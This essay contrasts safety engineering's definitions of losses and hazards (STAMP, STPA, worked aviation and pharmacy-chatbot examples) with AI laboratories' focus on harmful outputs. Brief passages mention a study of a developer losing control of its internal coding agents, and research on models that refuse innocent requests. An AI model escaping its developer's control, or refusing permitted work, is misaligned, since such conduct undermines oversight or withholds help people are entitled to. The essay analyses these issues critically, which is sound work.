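# Two definitions of AI safety: losses and hazardous system states, or harmful model outputs

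## How safety engineers and AI laboratories came to mean different things by safety

Safety engineering tries to keep aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and other technical systems from killing people or doing other serious damage. Safety engineers usually start with the outcomes that nobody will accept and work back to the ways a system could cause them. Companies that develop large AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also publish a great deal about safety, but much of what they measure under that name is what a model writes, such as whether it explains how to build a bomb or insults the user. Engineers and laboratories share most of their vocabulary but often mean different things by it. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), "safety" in generative AI can mean that a model does not make things up, while in autonomous aircraft it can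 mean that they do not collide.

### Model, output, product and system

People also use "the AI" for at least four things, and a claim about the safety of one may be false of another. The model is the trained program, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. An output is usually a reply, but a model that works as an agent also produces actions, such as sending a message or running a command. A product is what a company builds on the model, such as an app with its own instructions, data sources, filters and account rules. The wider system around the product includes users, operators, the company that decides what to fix and when, and perhaps a regulator.

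*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI system" in the widest sense, to include review processes and staff incentives as well as software. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) similarly includes technical artefacts, human agents and institutions.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website, and someone asks how much of a painkiller to take. The assistant gives the correct adult dose, which no content policy would forbid. But the same reply may lead to an overdose if the dose is for a small child, the website doesn't check the patient's age, and no pharmacist reads the conversations.

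This is why Kroll and colleagues call a model's score on a safety or alignment benchmark a property of a component. They think good scores are necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. They argue that treating a large model as a single component only hides the many parts, inputs and human choices that went into it. This answers the possible objection that a large model performs so many of a modern AI product's functions that testing the model comes close to testing the whole product.

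### From failed parts to inadequate control

In the older engineering view, accidents come from failed parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, illustrate this with a tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Breaking this chain at any link prevents the injury, so engineers add barriers, spare parts and thicker walls. They can also estimate how often each part fails and combine the figures to calculate the reliability of the whole system. The calculation is sound as long as parts behave the same way together as they do alone and fail more or less at random.

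Software does not fit the older view. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, contrasts random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can measure, with systematic software failures, which have a definite cause and go away only when somebody changes the design or whatever else produced them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of the older view, prefers not to speak of software failure at all. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that software contributes to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe. She and Khlaaf disagree mostly about the word "failure", since both reject failure rates as a way to find the problem.

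The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a standard example. The spacecraft's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. According to Leveson and Thomas, the legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements. The software began reading the sensors early, to spread the load on the processor, and it cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors and the software both worked as their makers expected.

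Their more everyday example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Calling the missing requirement or the ill-considered device a "failed part" would stretch the phrase to cover any mistake, and it would no longer help an engineer decide where to look.

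Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of how accidents happen. It treats safety as keeping a system's behaviour within constraints. The model still includes component failures, as one of several ways a system can break a constraint.

The basic unit is a control loop. In air traffic control, for example, the constraint is that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. A controller gives pilots instructions (control actions) and learns what is happening from radar and the pilots' replies (feedback). The controller also keeps a mental picture of where each aircraft is and where it will be in a minute, which Leveson calls the process model. The controller has to base every instruction on this picture. Aircraft can get too close if the controller reasons badly from a correct picture, if feedback is wrong, late or missing and the picture no longer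 matches the real traffic, or if a good instruction never reaches the cockpit.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, DC, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The fullest account is *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) by Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes that night, with as many as 12 aircraft on his frequency. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet. Their instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. The controller approved, and from then on he expected the helicopter to stay clear. Some 20 seconds before the collision, just after an automatic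 conflict alert, he told the crew to pass behind the jet, but a microphone key pressed in the helicopter for 0.8 seconds blocked the crucial words. The instructor pilot again reported the airplane in sight. Both times, the feedback reassured the controller even though his understanding of the situation was wrong.

Investigators found no structural or engine failure in either aircraft, but they did find that the helicopter's radio reception was poor. Because of this, the crew did not hear the word "circling" in the first warning, from which they might have learned how the jet was about to turn. The collision is therefore not a pure example of an accident without a faulty part.

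A better radio would still have left other hazards in place, though. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) discusses at length a helicopter route that ran directly beneath an approach path for airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which designed the route, had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but took no timely action. The airliner's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but the design ruled out its strongest alerts at such a low altitude. In STAMP's terms, the FAA is also a controller, with route designs as its control actions and reports of close encounters as its feedback. This slower control loop had been working poorly long before the collision.

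### Two engineering definitions of safety

Most industrial standards define safety in terms of risk. *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who write standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so the definition includes a value judgement. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, uses "unacceptable" instead of "not tolerable", and ISO/IEC treats the two as synonyms.

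Engineers therefore usually follow the procedure described in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They identify hazards (roughly, conditions that can lead to harm), assess and control the risk of each, set an acceptable level of risk, and write down an argument that the system meets it. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model that produces text biased against some groups. She rates the severity "critical", because the text might injure several people physically or mentally, and the likelihood "occasional", meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Whoever is responsible must then decide whether that combination is acceptable.

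Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, where a system's stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. A loss can be a death, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. The definition does not mention probability. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. An analyst who takes this approach to Khlaaf's biased model would ask who would notice the bias, how quickly the news would reach someone able to change the model or the product, and whether that person would have the authority to do it.

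One argument against using failure probabilities to judge safety is that they can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery maker that calculated a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours; in 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The other argument is that a low failure rate measures reliability rather than safety. Leveson gives the example of a gun fired in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, and then in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is far more dangerous in the mall.

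Not all safety engineers follow Leveson. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes freedom from unacceptable risk as a dominant definition of safety, especially in industry. Erik Hollnagel, another prominent safety researcher, has proposed defining safety as a state in which as many things as possible go right, which Leveson considers too vague to use. *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II and Safety III* (Aven, 2022) reviews their dispute and argues that the concept of risk remains useful for judging all of these approaches. This seems right at least for allocating effort. An engineer with forty possible improvements and money for five needs some idea of which dangers are likely, and one bad battery estimate does not show that such estimates are worthless.

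Engineers can also keep the risk-based definition without accepting the failed-parts view. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety terminology, points to ISO 21448, a standard that covers unreasonable risk from performance limits or foreseeable misuse even when nothing in the system has failed. Khlaaf uses likelihood and severity but rejects hardware methods for AI. So engineers disagree about how to express risk, but they largely agree that they should assess a system in its context of use.

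### Where the laboratories' usage comes from

The laboratories' usage has other roots. One is content moderation, in which online platforms decide which posts to allow and which to remove. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's paper on a set of models that moderate content for AI systems, describes a safety policy as guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable content in both user input and model output. Another is refusal training, in which developers teach a model to decline requests that their policy forbids. A third is the goal of a "helpful and harmless" assistant, a phrase from the title of a 2022 Anthropic paper on training with human feedback. The company's paper on Constitutional AI, from the same year, is subtitled "Harmlessness from AI feedback", and OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) cites both papers. The usage has spread beyond the laboratories. *AOR-Bench*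 (2026), a test of whether audio models refuse too much, has a "safety" setting that consists of an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest and to refuse improper requests politely. Researchers also speak of "exaggerated safety" when a model refuses innocent requests. The term is natural if safety means a tendency to refuse, but it would make little sense to an engineer of either school, since nobody can have too much freedom from unacceptable losses.

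Khlaaf objects that AI developers confuse safety with a system doing what its makers intend. Engineers call a statement of intended behaviour a requirement, and a system can meet all its requirements and still hurt someone. A content policy is a requirement, though an unusual one because it is written with harm in mind. It also covers harms that engineers traditionally left out. Fearnley and Habli note that researchers have proposed safety benchmarks for hate speech and sexual content, partly to protect users' mental wellbeing. Laboratories also have a practical reason to look at outputs, since they can test millions of them before release but will never see most of the households and offices where people act on them. It remains an open question how much anyone can learn about the safety of an AI system by judging its outputs against a policy, how much by starting from losses and tracing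 how the whole system could cause them, and what each method misses.

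## Losses: what stakeholders decide must not happen

### Turning values into losses

Leveson's approach to accidents includes a method for finding dangers in advance, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). It begins with a list of the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, each involving something they value. Leveson and Thomas chose the word "loss" because different industries use terms such as "accident", "mishap" or "adverse event", and may not mean quite the same thing by them.

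They suggest drawing up the list in three steps. Analysts identify the stakeholders, such as users, operators, producers and customers. The stakeholders say what they value or what they want the system to achieve. Each value or goal then becomes a loss, so that "keep a fleet of aircraft usable" turns into "loss of aircraft". For the pharmacy chain's chat assistant, a first attempt might look like this:

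| Stakeholder | What they value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Their health | L-1: Death or injury of a customer |
| Customers | Their privacy | L-2: Leak of health information |
| Customers and regulator | Access to sound advice about medicines | L-3: Customers cannot get the advice they need |
| Pharmacy chain | Its good name | L-4: Loss of reputation |
| Pharmacists | Their jobs | L-5: Loss of employment |

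Stakeholders can also rank the losses. Analysts later trace every problem they find to one or more losses, so they can use the ranking to put a problem that could kill someone ahead of one that could only embarrass the company. A loss may depend on things outside the designers' control, such as how much medicine a customer takes. Leveson and Thomas also want analysts to record any loss they leave out on purpose, so if the chain excludes L-5 from this analysis, it should write that down.

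A loss should not name a component or a cause. Leveson and Thomas give "brake failure" and "human error" as examples of what to avoid. Their reason, which they give for hazards but which also applies to losses, is that naming a cause at the start makes other causes easy to overlook. Suppose the chain had written "a customer takes an overdose because the assistant states the wrong dose". Its analysts would check the assistant's answers, find them correct, and perhaps never ask who was taking the medicine.

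Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator's software didn't show the slight downward pitch of an aircraft as it comes to a stop, and without that cue the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Anyone who defined the problem as "pilots damage the pedals" would have missed this cause and retrained the pilots, punished them or bought stronger pedals.

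By the same rule, a harmful output is not normally a loss. "The assistant explains how to make a poison" describes what one component does, and the loss would be somebody being poisoned. An insult or a leaked medical record is much closer to a loss, because the damage occurs as soon as someone reads the reply.

### Which harms count

Stakeholders can put almost anything on the list. Leveson and Thomas's sample losses include loss of customer satisfaction and loss of power generation, and they report that companies have begun to use STPA for quality and production engineering. Leveson defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, so under her definition customer dissatisfaction could be a safety problem. Leveson and Thomas partly avoid this in their handbook by asking analysts to decide at the outset whether to stick to "traditional safety goals", such as preventing deaths, or go beyond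 them. The list of losses sets the purpose of an analysis, but people can still disagree about how much of the analysis to call safety.

Much of safety science uses the word "loss" only for harm to health, property and the environment. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for this in *Risk of What?*. Hardly anyone disputes that physical harm is bad, so regulators could act on it without taking political sides. It is also easier to observe and measure than most other harm, and older systems could cause few other kinds. The restriction is harder to defend for AI. A citizen who misses an election because a chatbot gave the wrong date has suffered no physical harm, but an election office would surely call that a loss.

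Fearnley and Habli say that "safety" already means more in AI than it traditionally did. They call this "concept creep", a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning over time. In the 1970s, for instance, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. It now also covers milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts (vertical creep), and behaviour in new settings, such as workplaces and the internet (horizontal creep).

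Fearnley and Habli find both kinds of expansion in AI. The concept of safety has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, counted discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. Another horizontal expansion is to existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Vertically, safety now includes anxiety and emotional dependence on chatbots, which are usually less severe than the trauma that safety engineers already recognised.

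Existential risk is only partly an example of creep. Human extinction would mean deaths, which every safety engineer already counts as a loss, though the scale is unfamiliar and the causes are much harder to study. Fearnley and Habli point out that people who worry about existential risk also worry about humanity losing its agency and its capacity to create value, which are new kinds of loss.

They do not say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. One benefit they see is that risk assessors will consider more kinds of harm, how these interact, and what a developer gives up by reducing one rather than another. They also expect better safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer that can no longer assume "safe" means "physically safe" has to state which harms it has dealt with, and for whom.

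The drawbacks include disputes among researchers over whose concerns belong in the field, and a concept that may become too vague to use. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", in which developers pass off general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

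Much of the vagueness comes from using one word for many harms without saying which. Khlaaf made a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act in an interview with Christiane Weihe, *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*. She said the Act's notion of "systemic risk" lumps system safety together with societal, financial and economic risks that need very different remedies. A list of losses can be just as broad without this problem, because it lists each loss separately and analysts say which losses each hazard could lead to. This doesn't prevent overload, though, because a longer list takes more work and engineers may have no means of preventing some of the losses.

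Fearnley and colleagues propose a compromise, partly to avoid overload. They would add psychological harm to the traditional list of losses, partly because social media has already led regulators to take it seriously. But they would leave out systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, because they think current methods of identifying and evaluating risks cannot handle them. They would treat preventing systemic harms as part of making AI "ethical" rather than "safe".

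MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of reported incidents, from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories of harm. Ten categories come from an older list, and the tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Its method also limits which harms it can capture. It rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. This is a good reason to leave those harms out of a tool, but a weaker reason to decide that they have nothing to do with safety, since people may find a loss unacceptable long before anyone knows how to measure it.

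Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety research. They argue that if AI safety were only a branch of safety engineering, its methods would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, philosophical work on what it means to align AI with human values, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training, even though any of these might prevent harm. Funders and politicians who adopted the engineering definition would neglect such work, and companies could claim to be committed to safety while ignoring it.

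This argument is stronger against some versions of engineering than others. Leveson and Thomas treat regulation, law and insurance as ways to control a system, so a licensing scheme fits their approach fairly well. Research on power-seeking in future AI fits less well, because STPA needs a particular system to analyse, even if it exists only as a design. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make their own definition look better by imagining a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Such a community would of course do better than one with an additional restriction, but a real community has to guess which projects will help, and it might guess better if it favoured methods with a track record.

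Even their definition is narrower in one way than a list of losses. It excludes work on power and legitimacy, and on justice for people AI has already harmed, because that work's main aim is not to reduce harm. But someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's software may value being able to challenge the decision. In STPA, stakeholders could list losing that ability as a loss, alongside injury and death.

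### Who decides

Leveson and Thomas say that any loss a stakeholder finds unacceptable can count, but also that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. These two criteria can conflict. If the pharmacists want L-5 on the list and the chain's management doesn't, the three steps don't determine whether to include it. This isn't a serious problem for many engineering projects. A space agency that pays for a satellite, for example, can decide for itself how bad it would be to lose the scientific data. The problem becomes serious when the people who would suffer the loss have no say in the project.

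Ranking losses also requires value judgements that no calculation can replace. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) illustrates this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Suppose one accident disables 365 people for a day each, and another disables one person for a year. The accidents are equally bad if harm adds up, but the second is worse if each further day of a person's disability matters more than the last. Starr thought that democracies use both ways of counting, while autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on totals. He held that the technologist's job in a democracy ends with quantifying the risks.

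Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have overstepped this limit, above all in military and national security applications, by deciding for everyone else how much harm is tolerable. They want civil society, legislatures and judicial bodies to deliberate on that question together. They cite nuclear power as a precedent, saying that elected representatives, regulators and experts settled such questions about it even during the Cold War.

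The precedent is less clear-cut than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Starr recommended an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power, about 100 deaths a year per million people, because people normally accept routine risks of that size. This was a recommendation rather than a decision, but it went beyond measuring risk. Khlaaf and Myers West also acknowledge that a society can take years or decades to agree on what it will tolerate, while AI companies release new models every few months. Some company frameworks and laws now contain numerical thresholds for harm, but whoever is building the product still makes many of the decisions.

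*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined how companies justify having this role. The study took 25 documents from each of the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and analysed how their language builds the companies' authority. OpenAI, for example, argued that it could not address the social effects of very advanced AI through policy and safety advocacy alone, and had to be at the cutting edge of the technology. It also publicised a safety committee with well-known experts, while Anthropic presented an independent trust that helps guide its leadership. All three companies described safety as a responsibility they share with users and governments, but they were much vaguer about who would be accountable if someone got hurt.

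Google wrote that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the vast majority of cases, but that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the standards to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues read this as a way for Google to strengthen its authority over everything else. It could equally be a sincere concession, and it is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want. The study is a close reading of public documents, so it cannot show how the companies make decisions. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) similarly concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their different cultures, claim authority over the future of AI in much the same way. It leaves open which institutions would let outsiders contest that authority.

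Somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are before asking them can help. The pharmacy table mistakenly leaves some people out. L-1 is the death or injury of a customer, and a small child who gets an overdose is not a customer. Leveson and Thomas's sample wording, "loss of life or injury to people", would have covered the child.

Broad wording doesn't help when a whole type of loss is missing. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that automated public services can harm marginalised groups while working as usual, even if they seem to benefit people in general. An analyst who asks only what "the user" values may never hear about this harm. Researchers and companies miss some losses too. *Brainrot* (2026) finds that discrimination and hate speech have been among the main safety concerns in generative AI from the beginning, but argues that the field overlooks addiction and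 the loss of skills. The pharmacy table lists neither, although pharmacists who leave dosage questions to the assistant may get worse at answering them.

Still, people can at least see what is on an explicit list and argue about what is missing. The MIT tracker is a modest example. Its makers started with somebody else's categories, added three they thought were missing, and stated publicly what they still could not capture. Leveson and Thomas's rule about recording exclusions serves the same purpose, but it only covers losses that someone considered and rejected, so it would not have identified the child or the pharmacists' skills. To find those, the chain would have to show its list to people outside the project, such as parents and the pharmacists, and give someone the authority to change it when those people object.

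## Hazards: unsafe states of a whole system

Once stakeholders have agreed on the losses, analysts using STPA look for the hazards that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of a system, or a set of conditions in it, that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are at their worst.

### The plant and the wind

Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that work together towards a goal. Its environment is everything else that affects the outcome. Analysts have to choose the system boundary, because no physical fact determines where it lies. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include the parts that the designers have some control over.

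They give the example of a nuclear power plant. People may die if the plant releases radioactive material while the wind is blowing towards a nearby city. The engineers can't control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, but they can control the release. So the deaths are the loss, the release is the hazard, and the wind and the city are part of the environment. Without this distinction, the engineers would have to guarantee that nobody dies, which depends partly on the wind.

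A release that blows out to sea may hurt nobody. It still counts as a hazard, because the engineers have to assume the worst wind rather than hope for a good one. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson puts the relationship in one line:

Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

She also points out that the environment can get worse while the system stays the same. A company may build a chemical plant far from any town, and people may then move closer because they work there or because land near a smelly plant is cheap. If the owners relied on distance to protect people, they lose that protection without changing anything at the plant.

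### Writing a hazard down

Leveson and Thomas give three criteria. A hazard must be a state or condition of the system, as opposed to a fault in one component or a feature of the environment. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. And it must be something to prevent. They also provide a template:

Hazard = system + unsafe condition + link to losses

The hazard "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight [L-1, L-2]" fits the template. The system is the aircraft, the unsafe condition is that they are too close together, and L-1 and L-2 are entries in the list of losses, here death or injury and damage to the aircraft. Analysts can then invert the hazard to get a safety constraint, that aircraft must keep the minimum distance. They can add a second constraint in case the first fails, that the violation must be detected and a collision prevented. Neither constraint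 requires a particular device, so designers are free to look for the best solution.

"Brake failure" is also unsuitable as a hazard, because it describes a component rather than the whole system. An aircraft can fail to stop in time even when its brakes work. In one accident that Leveson and Thomas describe, the runway was so wet that the wheels slid instead of spinning. The software used wheel speed as one sign that the aircraft had landed, so it blocked the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. The hazard "aircraft leaves the runway" covers this accident as well as one caused by brake failure.

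"Unsafe flight" is circular, since the list of hazards is supposed to specify what "unsafe" means. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts who wrote hazards like this struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases. The problem with "aircraft in flight" is that an airline can't operate without it, even though it is a system state that could lead to a loss in bad enough weather.

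### The everyday meaning of "hazard"

Many people, including many safety engineers, use the word "hazard" more broadly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* follows the ISO/IEC guide in calling a hazard a "potential source of harm". *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes its terms from ISO 12100, a standard for machinery. In that standard, a hot surface or sharp edge is a hazard, and a person's exposure to it is a hazardous situation, which may lead to harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark for chatbots, uses the word for categories of content in their replies.

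People in aviation often call a mountain in an aircraft's path a hazard. For Leveson, the hazard is that the aircraft is flying too close to the mountain, because designers can do something about the aircraft. In a 1998 article, the system safety researcher Peter Ladkin noted that drivers would call a football bouncing into the road, with a child running after it, a hazard, although it would cause no accident if the car were moving at 0.001 km/h. He thought it mattered little whether "hazard" referred to the road or the car, as long as engineers considered both.

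Leveson objects to the broader usage because nearly every state of a system could lead to harm, so the list of hazards has no natural end. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, for example, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analyzed an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They defined a hazard as a state that may lead to a loss in certain scenarios, and deliberately looked beyond the usual system boundary. With the help of a language model, they found 1,159 hazards, partly because they had started with 145 losses for 20 stakeholders. They merged the hazards into 50, but Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten, because people find it hard to see what is missing from a long list.

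Some of the 50 would not meet the stricter criteria. One is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring its performance and users' feedback. The missing dashboard could explain why nobody notices that the assistant is sending people to flooded trails, but it isn't itself the dangerous state. Another, that the system recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions", is close to a well-formed hazard, though the hazardous conditions should be specified. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated it without a systematic search, so a loose definition may still be useful for a first round of ideas.

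### Candidate hazards for an AI assistant

The pharmacy chain's analysts might begin with "the model hallucinates", meaning that it makes things up. This has the same problem as "brake failure", so they should keep it only as a possible cause to consider in a later step.

"The assistant gives an unsafe answer" is a circular description of a hazard, like "unsafe flight", and replacing "unsafe" with "harmful" would not help. "The model knows chemistry" resembles "aircraft in flight", because it describes a state the system needs to be in to be useful. Somebody could use the knowledge to make a poison, but an assistant without it could not explain why two medicines are dangerous together. AI laboratories sometimes treat a model's knowledge as a reason for stronger safeguards, but this determines when to add controls and doesn't describe what must never happen.

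A better candidate would be:

H-1: The pharmacy's advice service recommends a dose without establishing that it suits the patient [L-1]

The system is the whole service, including the assistant, the website, the dosing data and any pharmacists who supervise it. In the worst case, the patient is a small child and the parent follows the advice immediately. The chain can prevent H-1 without closing the service, for example by asking for the patient's age and weight or passing the question to a pharmacist. H-1 does not specify the cause. The model may have invented the dose, the website may not have passed on the child's age, or somebody may have forgotten to update the dosing data. L-1 covers injury to anyone, not only to customers.

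Khlaaf uses "hazard" in a broader sense and lists biased text from a language model as one. In an STPA of a bank's lending service, the model would be one component and its biased text a cause of the hazard. The hazard itself might be that the bank treats equally creditworthy applicants differently because of their ethnicity. But if the model alone is the system under analysis, biased text could be a hazard.

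### Model, product or society

Leveson illustrates the effect of the boundary with an automatic door. Considered alone, the door's obvious hazard is closing on someone. In a building, people must also be able to escape a fire, so designers might require that anyone can open the door at any time. On a train, the same rule would let passengers open the door while the train is moving at full speed. Studying or testing the door alone could not reveal that hazard.

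The boundary makes a similar difference for the pharmacy:

| System | Outside the boundary | Possible hazard, linked to L-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The website, customers and patients | The model presents a dose as right for everyone when it depends on age or weight |
| The product | Customers and patients | The service recommends a dose without establishing that it suits the patient |
| Society's arrangements for selling and using medicines | What each family does at home | Families have medicines at home without clear dosing instructions for children |

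The developer can train the model to mention age but can't make the pharmacy ask about it. The pharmacy can ask, but it may have no control over what the manufacturer prints on the packet. A regulator could change that. Leveson recommends analysing the larger system before its parts, because a hazard that is hard to control in one part may be easy to control in another. A developer who considers only the model might teach it to refuse all questions about doses, when one extra question on the website would have prevented most of the danger.

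An analysis can draw a narrow boundary and still list a broad range of losses. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) keep both narrow in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analyses how an AI developer might lose control of the coding agents it uses internally. They draw the boundary around the company, and all six losses on their list are the company's own, such as lost revenue, a damaged reputation and loss of control over its code. They assign loss of life to society, which they call a higher-level stakeholder. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, but worry that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse.

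The nuclear example suggests that the list of losses could have included deaths without much difficulty. The plant's engineers put the city outside their boundary but still count deaths there as a loss, because the boundary only limits what they have to control. If deaths aren't on the list, a hazard that could kill outsiders is ranked only by the damage it would do to the company.

### When any answer could help cause a loss

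STPA doesn't require a physical process. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) mentions its use for Google Maps, where engineers control a virtual map made only of data. But the definition of a hazard is hard to apply to information, because a worst-case reader can find a bad use for almost any of it. A burglar can use a pharmacy's opening hours, and a poisoner can choose what to buy from a list of medicines that parents should lock away. Analysts can't simply ignore such readers. A presentation from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, uses the same definition for hazards and security vulnerabilities and counts intentional losses.

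If every answer is a hazard, the matching constraint is that the service must never answer. That would also be unsafe, because a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets may urgently need to know whether the amount is dangerous and, in the worst case, has nobody else to ask.

Ladkin describes a version of this problem in aviation in a later glossary, *Definitions and Terminology*. He considers limiting the worst case to conditions that could plausibly occur, but notes that a routine commercial flight would still be a hazard, because a strong enough storm could make the pilots lose control. He leaves the solution to further research. The limit rules out some far-fetched scenarios about what a chatbot's reader might do, but a chatbot with millions of users will eventually have most kinds of plausible reader, including poisoners.

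Ladkin's 1998 article gives aircraft designers another way to avoid counting takeoff as a hazard. Leveson's definition at the time said that a hazard, together with conditions in the environment, would lead "inevitably" to an accident. Taking off does not normally meet this definition, because an aircraft usually has to get into some further state, such as flying too low near a mountain, before a crash becomes inevitable, and the crew can keep it out of that state. This reasoning does not carry over to a chat service's answer, because the service may have no further chance to intervene once the customer has read the answer and closed the chat. Everything else then happens in an environment that analysts must assume to be at its worst. Leveson's 2026 definition, in which a hazard is a state for which there are conditions under which a loss "can occur", is looser and would exclude even less.

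Hazards must therefore be identified mainly by the rule that a hazard is something to prevent. Leveson uses this rule to exclude states that a system must normally be in to do its job. It excludes "the service answers questions", but it doesn't separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. For air traffic, engineers replaced "two aircraft in the air" with "two aircraft too close together", and someone had to set the minimum distance. The pharmacy can similarly use official dosing tables to decide which answers are unacceptable. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent standard for most topics, and its purpose is so broad that almost any answer serves it.

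In his glossary, Ladkin prefers to define a hazard as something that substantially raises risk. This works well for the opening hours, which add little risk because the burglar could read them on the door. But somebody has to estimate how much each answer adds to the risk and decide what counts as substantial. Ladkin had criticised a similar proposal in 1998, using an imaginary world of three objects that change at random, one step at a time. Two objects form the system, the third is its environment, and one of the 27 possible combined states is a loss.

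The loss occurs in 49/162 of all runs, or about 30%. In about four-fifths of the runs with a loss, the system is not beforehand in a hazardous state as Leveson then defined it. The environment is already at its worst, and the system's next step is the accident. Ladkin showed that replacing "inevitably" in the definition with a minimum likelihood would not solve the problem. A low minimum makes every state from which an accident is possible a hazard, while a high one still leaves most of the accidents with no hazard before them.

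This is a serious objection to calculating risk from hazards alone. It also matters for STPA, which uses hazards to decide what a system must not do. Every loss in Ladkin's world involves the same system state. A rule against entering that state would prevent every loss, but it would also make the system useless, because the system has to pass through that state to reach its goal. A developer who forbids a chatbot from giving any answer that could help someone do harm would make it useless in much the same way.

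*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes how British safety regulation deals with hazards that designers cannot remove. They reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that reducing it further would take effort grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what is left. This is a sensible way to treat the risk that remains after an analysis, but it can't replace the analysis, because nobody could go through a list of every answer a model could give.

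The most promising solution is to describe a relation between the answer and the person who receives it, much as "too close together" describes a relation between two aircraft. Nuclear weapons are an extreme example because they are meant to cause destruction. *Engineering a Safer World* lists four hazards that the US Department of Defense requires their producers to consider. These include launching a weapon by accident and launching one deliberately without orders from a competent authority, but not the weapon exploding. The same launch can be a hazard or the intended use, depending on who authorised it.

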